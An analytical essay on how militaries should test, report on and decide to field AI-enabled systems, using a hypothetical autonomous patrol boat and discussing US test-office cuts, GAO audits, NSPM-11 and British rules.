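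Suppose the model and the staff each make 280 decisions over two weeks and disagree on 60. Experienced officers can judge those 60 without knowing which answer came from the model. They should also judge a sample of the 220 agreements, because the model and the staff may have made the same mistake. Testers should not assume the staff's choice is correct, as the 48 per cent in the Air Force's experiment suggests. They can then use the stored reports as a regression set for the next version.

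Often nobody can find out whether a rejected recommendation would have worked. If the model recommended sending a boat to the northern bay and the officers sent it south, no one was there to see whether a smuggler passed through the bay. The smugglers also have no chance to adapt to patterns in the model's recommendations.

Silent running does not show how people respond to the advice, including whether they over-rely on it. One operator in the third DASH experiment began as a sceptic but came to see the tools' output as a starting point. She described some of it as "about 80% solutions", and said that this increased her trust. The navy needs to know whether people like her find and repair the other 20 per cent in service when they are tired. After silent running, it should therefore give the model to some crews in an exercise, plant errors in the model's advice, and compare their decisions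 with those of crews working without it.

### What thirty days allow

The Pentagon's rule that it must adopt leading models within 30 days of release leaves time for a useful test, if most of the preparation happens before the release. The schedule might look like this:

| Days | Test | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Fix the version and settings; run stored cases for each use, several times each | Regression set with agreed answers |
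| 4–12 | Missing and contradictory reports, legal limits, deliberate attacks, any compressed version | Red team and legal reviewers |
| 6–20 | Silent running beside the staff | Network access and independent judges |
| 15–26 | Exercise with planted errors, with and without the model | Trained crews and a simulator |
| 27–30 | Separate verdict on each use; triggers for retesting | Pass marks agreed in advance |

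Testers need to run each stored case more than once because a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. The supplier also has to guarantee that the model stays fixed during the test. If the supplier can change the model without changing its name, the verdict on day 30 may apply to a version that has already been replaced.

A month is too short to see how reliance on the model grows over half a year, how opponents adapt, or how the model performs in another season. It is also too short to establish that serious errors are rare enough. On day 30, the navy could reasonably adopt the model for summaries, keep it running silently for patrol suggestions, and keep the previous model as a fallback.

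The schedule also covers only one new model at a time. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight suppliers of leading models on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If each supplier released a new model every two months, testers would have to start four of these schedules every month. They could automate the stored cases for all of the models, but they would run out of judges and crews.

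## Reporting the results and deciding whether to field the system

The person who decides whether the patrol boats enter service has probably not watched any of the trials and will read a few pages at most. Before a major American programme enters full-rate production, the director of operational test and evaluation must report to Congress and the defense secretary on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. But the director has no veto, and officials can go ahead with a system that did badly. An unfavourable report is useful only if officials can see from it what is likely to go wrong, and when.

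### What a verdict should contain

A useful claim about test results states the version tested, the users, the task, the conditions and the level of performance. It should be specific enough for later experience to prove it wrong. "The boat is operationally effective" claims too much, because nobody tested the boat in every condition the navy will meet. "The boat succeeded in 52 of 60 trials" is accurate, but the commander still has to work out whether that result applies to a foggy night.

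For each test limitation, the testers should then state whether it probably made the system look better or worse than it is. Safety restrictions mostly remove hard cases, so most of them make the system look better. The errors from a long list of limitations therefore rarely cancel out, though a reader may assume they do if the testers don't give the directions. A few limitations make the system look worse, and when the testers can't tell, they should write "unknown".

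Every limitation should also lead to a restriction on use, or to a stated reason for having none. If fog is mentioned only on page 40 of an annex, commanders are likely to miss it and send the boats out in fog.

### A sample verdict for the patrol boat

Suppose the navy has run the 60 trials described earlier, ten on each of four days and two nights. It wants the boat to succeed in at least 75 per cent of encounters by day and at least 75 per cent at night. All the figures are invented, and the ranges allow for the correlation between trials on the same outing.

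| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Software version 4.2 with the limiter at its service setting; two sailors ashore with standard training |
| Result by day | Boat kept its suspect in 38 of 40 encounters (95%; plausible range 84–100%) |
| Result at night | Boat kept its suspect in 14 of 20 encounters (70%; plausible range 36–100%) |
| Verdict | Effective by day within the conditions tested. The trials do not show whether the boat meets the requirement at night |

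The limitations follow, with the restrictions that the testers recommend:

| Test limitation | Likely direction of error | Restriction on use |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic only in calm seas by day | Overstates success and safety | Except in calm daylight, break off if more than eight vessels are within a mile |
| No waves above 1.5 m | Overstates success | Stay in harbour if the forecast is above 1.5 m |
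| Only two nights | Unknown | Crewed launches keep the night patrols until the navy has tested twelve more nights |
| No live trial in fog | Overstates success | Return if visibility falls below a mile |
| Jamming came through a cable that bypassed the antenna | Understates resistance if the antenna can block signals from one direction | None |
| Safety operator watched every trial | Unknown; sailors may have relaxed or tried harder | None; plant errors during the first month of service |
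| Opposing crews had only three weeks to learn | Overstates long-term success | Verdict expires after six months |

The first two columns come largely from the register of safety restrictions, so a team that has kept the register up to date can write them in an afternoon. The third column takes more judgement, because sailors must be able to recognise and obey each restriction. A limit of eight vessels on the radar screen is clearer than "avoid dense traffic", which every watch would interpret differently. Where possible, the boat's software should enforce the limit too.

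Restrictions can also reduce performance, and the commander should see by how much. Half of all encounters happen at night. If crewed launches keep track of 60 per cent of suspects then, using the boats by day and the launches at night gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 per cent overall. Using the boats round the clock would give 82.5 per cent if the night result is right, but only about 65 per cent if the true night rate is at the bottom of its range. The night restriction therefore lowers the overall rate by about five points on the best estimate, but avoids a loss of about 12.5 points if the true night rate is that low.

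A smuggler who learns that the boats stay in harbour when waves exceed 1.5 metres will wait for a rough sea. This is a good reason to keep exact limits out of a public report, but it doesn't justify withholding the whole report.

### What a delay costs

While the navy tests for twelve more nights, sailors keep going out in crewed launches, and some of them may get hurt. Test reports rarely mention such risks of delay, but the argument for speed starts from them. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always behave as intended. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It also makes delivering new models within thirty days of their public release a primary criterion for buying them.

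Whether delay or haste is worse depends on numbers that the strategy does not provide. Suppose waiting costs *c* injuries a month for *D* months. Let *q* be the chance that the boat has a serious hidden fault, *r* the chance that further testing would find it, *h* the injuries it would cause each month in service, and *T* the months until users found it and the navy fixed it. If the navy would also fix any fault that testing revealed, then further testing prevents more injuries than it causes when

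*q* × *r* × *h* × *T* > *c* × *D*.

In an invented example, a three-month delay leads to 0.6 injuries, at 0.2 a month. If *q* is 0.1, *r* is 0.8, *h* is 1.5 and *T* is 8 months, testing prevents 0.96 injuries, so the navy should wait. If users would find the fault and get it fixed within 4 months, testing prevents only 0.48, and the navy should field the boat now. In a war, *c* might double, and the same delay would lead to 1.2 injuries. Fielding at once would then be better even with the slower repair, so a force under attack can be right to field a system that it should keep testing in peacetime.

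The sum counts only injuries and treats them all alike. Some commanders would weigh an injury to a fisherman whom the boat rams differently from an injury to a sailor on a launch, because the sailor accepted some risk by joining the navy and the fisherman did not.

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the Pentagon's approach in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times. A programme can do this by testing harder and sooner and accepting that it will wreck some prototypes, which moves risk from the battlefield to the range. If it takes on acquisition risk by skipping tests instead, it increases operational risk, because the faults will still be there when troops use the system.

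### What combat reveals and what it loses

Ukraine has gone furthest in testing weapons at the front. In July 2025 its government-backed defence technology organisation, Brave1, began inviting foreign companies to send weapons to be tested in combat. The company trains Ukrainian troops online, and the troops use the weapon against Russian forces and report back. No test range can match this realism, because the users are ordinary soldiers facing an enemy who is trying to kill them.

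Combat also shows how quickly an opponent can adapt. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2023 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. The shell has no learned component, but an accurate test report on any system can likewise become badly wrong within two months if an opponent adapts.

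Figures like Patt's require someone to count the misses, which is where combat evidence is weakest. Suppose a unit launches 200 drones and has video of 60 hits and 20 misses, but no record of the other 120. The success rate among the recorded flights is 75 per cent, but the true rate for all 200 could be from 30 to 90 per cent. Ukraine also gives units points they can exchange for equipment when video confirms a hit. This is a sensible way to send drones to the crews who use them best, but it gives units no reward for recording misses.

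Advocates of fielding systems quickly can reply that software keeps its own logs, so an AI system in service may leave better records than a rifle. The patrol boat, for example, could store every image and command. But a drone that explodes may destroy its logs, and investigators cannot learn from any log about a target that the system never detected.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of the operational test office, argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that modern forces depend on many systems working together, so one untested connection can cause the rest to fail. They imagine a mission that fails because a particular drone can't join a particular network under certain conditions. A unit that tries out one new drone at a time might not encounter that combination until a large battle.

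### Early fielding as a controlled trial

The two camps agree more than their language suggests, since both want to experiment in the field. The January strategy promises to measure success by "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators in days. Schmidt and Guertin want frontline units to become "living testbeds", with prototypes working alongside proven systems, but always in a controlled and reversible way.

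A field trial is a test only if someone has decided beforehand what result would count as failure. Giving a unit new equipment and asking for comments does not meet that condition. In a controlled trial of the patrol boat, the navy might put two of its four boats on daytime duty under the restrictions in the sample verdict. A coin toss each morning would decide whether a boat or a crewed launch covers the northern bay, and shore radar would record the vessels that either one misses. The navy would keep the launches and their crews so that it could withdraw the boats overnight. It would also write down beforehand that a single unplanned approach within 50 metres of a vessel will stop the trial.

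The coin toss keeps the duty officer from biasing the comparison by giving the quiet mornings to the boats or to the launches, as would probably happen if the officer chose, depending on the officer's opinion of the boats. After sixty mornings, the navy would know how much better or worse the boats are than what it already has, which the original test did not measure.

Fielding the boats under restrictions would give the navy no evidence of how they perform at night, in rough seas or in fog, because the restrictions rule out those conditions. A restricted test leaves the same gap, but with restricted fielding the navy can lift the restrictions one at a time as evidence comes in. Restricted fielding also involves people who never joined a trial, so the safety review should also cover the first months of service, and the harbour authority should know which bay the boats are using.

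The strategy's own measures of success would not do this job. It bases future funding mainly on metrics of "AI system usage and mission impact." Mission impact is the right thing to measure, but measuring it requires a comparison such as the coin toss. Usage is a poor substitute because it would be high even if sailors accepted every wrong label from the classifier.

### Who should judge

Programme managers have reasons to overlook faults, because their budgets and careers depend on delivering the system on time and a fault discovered late threatens both. GAO has found that programmes regularly start from unrealistic business cases, including optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests. When testing finds problems, costs rise, dates slip, and the programme blames testing for the delay. GAO compares testing to the canary in a coal mine because it reveals faults that already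 exist.

Schmidt and Guertin conclude that someone outside the programme must run or oversee the final trials. They write that independent operational tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that company reports and demonstrations had hidden. The article does not list the cases, and they are defending an office they led. However, Guertin later ran the Navy's research and acquisition, a $130 billion portfolio, so he has also worked on the side that has to wait for testing.

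One objection is that independent testers are biased too, towards caution. They can expect an inquiry if a system they passed kills someone, but not if they hold one back and soldiers go without it for another year. The Pentagon has begun to correct this for defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a memo now requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The memo covers approvals in general rather than testing specifically.

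Requiring an official who refuses a request to record the danger of delay is a good idea, and an official who waives a test should likewise have to record which fault the test might have found. At present, the pressure is only toward removing tests. Hegseth has said that the department now treats barriers such as testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The January strategy does not require its Barrier Removal Board to publish the waivers it grants or to estimate the harm they might cause.

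Schmidt and Guertin also argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits are unknown. The West Point experiment gives this some support, since cadets changed their answers more readily when told that their adviser had been extensively tested. But people also follow advice they have no reason to trust, so a lack of testing may lead them to overuse a system as easily as to neglect it. Removing rules has not guaranteed speed either. The strategy called for first demonstrations of its priority projects within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed that July deadline. The cause is not public, so the delay doesn't show that testing would have helped.

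### The cuts at the operational test office

The US office that independently assesses operational tests is now much smaller. GAO reported in June 2026 that the reorganisation begun in May 2025 had streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity to oversee tests. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

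After the cuts, the office had fewer programmes but more work for each person. Before the cuts, it had about two programmes for each authorised civilian position. With 173 programmes and the 45 positions it had regained by September 2025, it had nearly four. It had also lost contractors and, for about two months, access to the test data that a contractor managed for it. Staff told GAO of gaps in expertise, and Military Times gives electronic warfare as one example. A gap there makes it harder to judge how a system with a learned component behaves under jamming.

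The least supervised programmes are on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. As of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to increase its oversight. Its staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

GAO's audit is strong evidence that oversight has decreased, but not that a faulty weapon has reached the troops. Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no such case. Some of the 92 programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The warnings about avoided tests come from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and describe what the services could do rather than what they have done. Any harm would also take years to appear, because the office exists to find faults that would otherwise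 stay hidden until combat.

GAO made no formal recommendations, but in its covering letter it raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes. A legal requirement would close the largest gap, because as long as oversight is required only by policy, a service can choose the fast track partly to avoid scrutiny.

In August 2026 two Democratic critics of the cuts, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth to demand that he reverse them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected to the removal of the office's annual reports from its website. The statute they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress, but it is less clear whether it also requires a public web page. They argue that Congress always intended publication. Without the reports online, a commander, a journalist or an allied navy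 can no longer easily compare a new verdict with the office's earlier ones.

### Testing sooner instead of testing less

GAO's December 2025 audit suggests that military programmes could deliver faster without skipping tests. Major American programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles, use digital copies of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. The policies for the acquisition tracks that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out.

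The Pentagon and the services accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy turned down a requirement that test plans include formal agreements on continuing user feedback. It plans only to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning groups. For the patrol boat, that could mean no sailor from the receiving unit sees the screens until the design is almost final.

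All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon aims to revise its test policies by the end of 2026 and its acquisition policies by January 2028. The Army and Navy aim to revise their test policies by the end of 2027. The January strategy calls for a new AI model in thirty days, but the rules for earlier testing will take up to two years to complete.

The audit covered written policies and the documents of eight programmes. It shows that the rules don't require iterative testing, but not how much time such testing would save. Companies that test their products in short cycles also don't face an enemy trying to defeat those products. GAO did not assess Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition overhaul, which came after GAO had sent out its draft. The overhaul calls for better test infrastructure, which fits GAO's advice, and for less test oversight, which GAO had not recommended.

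### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 under the number GAO-27-107837, looks at AI projects directly. GAO asked one official from each of ten projects about the Pentagon's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which the department adopted in 2021. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main answers:

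| Answer | Officials |
|---|---|
| Team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 of 10 |
| Project's requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |

The last answer matters most for a fielding decision. A verdict with an expiry date, or a restriction that depends on early experience, is useful only if someone monitors the system. But "don't know" does not mean "no", and some of the projects were at an early stage. The first answer is hard to interpret. Six teams had found risks, as careful teams should, and the other four may have had safe projects or may not have looked.

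The department had 378 AI uses in February 2026. GAO selected its ten projects rather than drawing them at random, so the answers can't give a rate for the whole department. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The answers are also the officials' own accounts, not findings from an inspection. The survey does show that projects with these gaps exist, including among tools that identify targets.

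The division that promotes the tenets had only three of its ten authorized posts filled in February. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that discusses such issues. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October, NPR reports. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, so a project can ignore them without breaking any regulation.

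### NSPM-11 and later changes

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to assure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It requires rigorous testing, and its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can cite that definition to argue for trials in the conditions that safety restrictions tend to remove.

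The memorandum also requires that no company be able to materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The main purpose of this requirement is to stop suppliers from switching off or limiting their models. It would also help testers, because a supplier could no longer make their results out of date by replacing the tested version without the government knowing.

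Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The text mostly supports them. It orders the defense secretary (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI, but it does not specify who will use them to judge each system. It asks for an AI test range only in a roadmap, subject to available funds. Kane and Chaudhry also criticize the thirty-day rule for new models, which they wrongly attribute to the memorandum. That rule comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum asks only for access "without delay".

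Two of the memorandum's deadlines have passed. The Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September, and the standard test methods were due on 3 October. As of early December, neither appears to be public. The test methods may exist anyway, since the memorandum allows their authors to keep them classified.

The 2023 directive applies until a new one appears. According to Breaking Defense, it requires senior reviews of an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need. Congress may also add rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

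The next change, which may be larger, is the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September to bring the services' drone efforts together. Its initial capability is due by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners will seek acquisition powers from Congress, and that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A command that both buys drones and fights with them would get feedback from users quickly, but it would also be judging its own purchases unless Congress or the Pentagon gives someone outside it the authority to test them.

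### The British alternative

The United Kingdom relies more on named individuals than on an outside judge. Its main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They cover AI throughout its life and require each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams assess the ethical risk of their system, and greater risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers.

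Britain has no close equivalent of the American director, who has the legal power to approve operational test plans and a duty to report the results to the legislature. Its Defence Safety Authority is independent of the commands that use the equipment, but it regulates safety and doesn't judge whether a system is effective. A Responsible AI Senior Officer works for the organisation that wants the system, and so faces some of the same pressure as a programme manager.

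The British approach may still offer more for a small system. Forty patrol boats at $800,000 each would cost $32 million, far too little to count as a major American programme. Unless the director added them to the oversight list, the independence that Schmidt and Guertin defend would not extend to them, and the Navy's own test agency would give the final verdict. A British officer would at least have to sign the decision. The American navy could adopt that rule at almost no cost by having one officer sign the restrictions in the verdict and requiring a second signature from the test agency before anyone lifts them.
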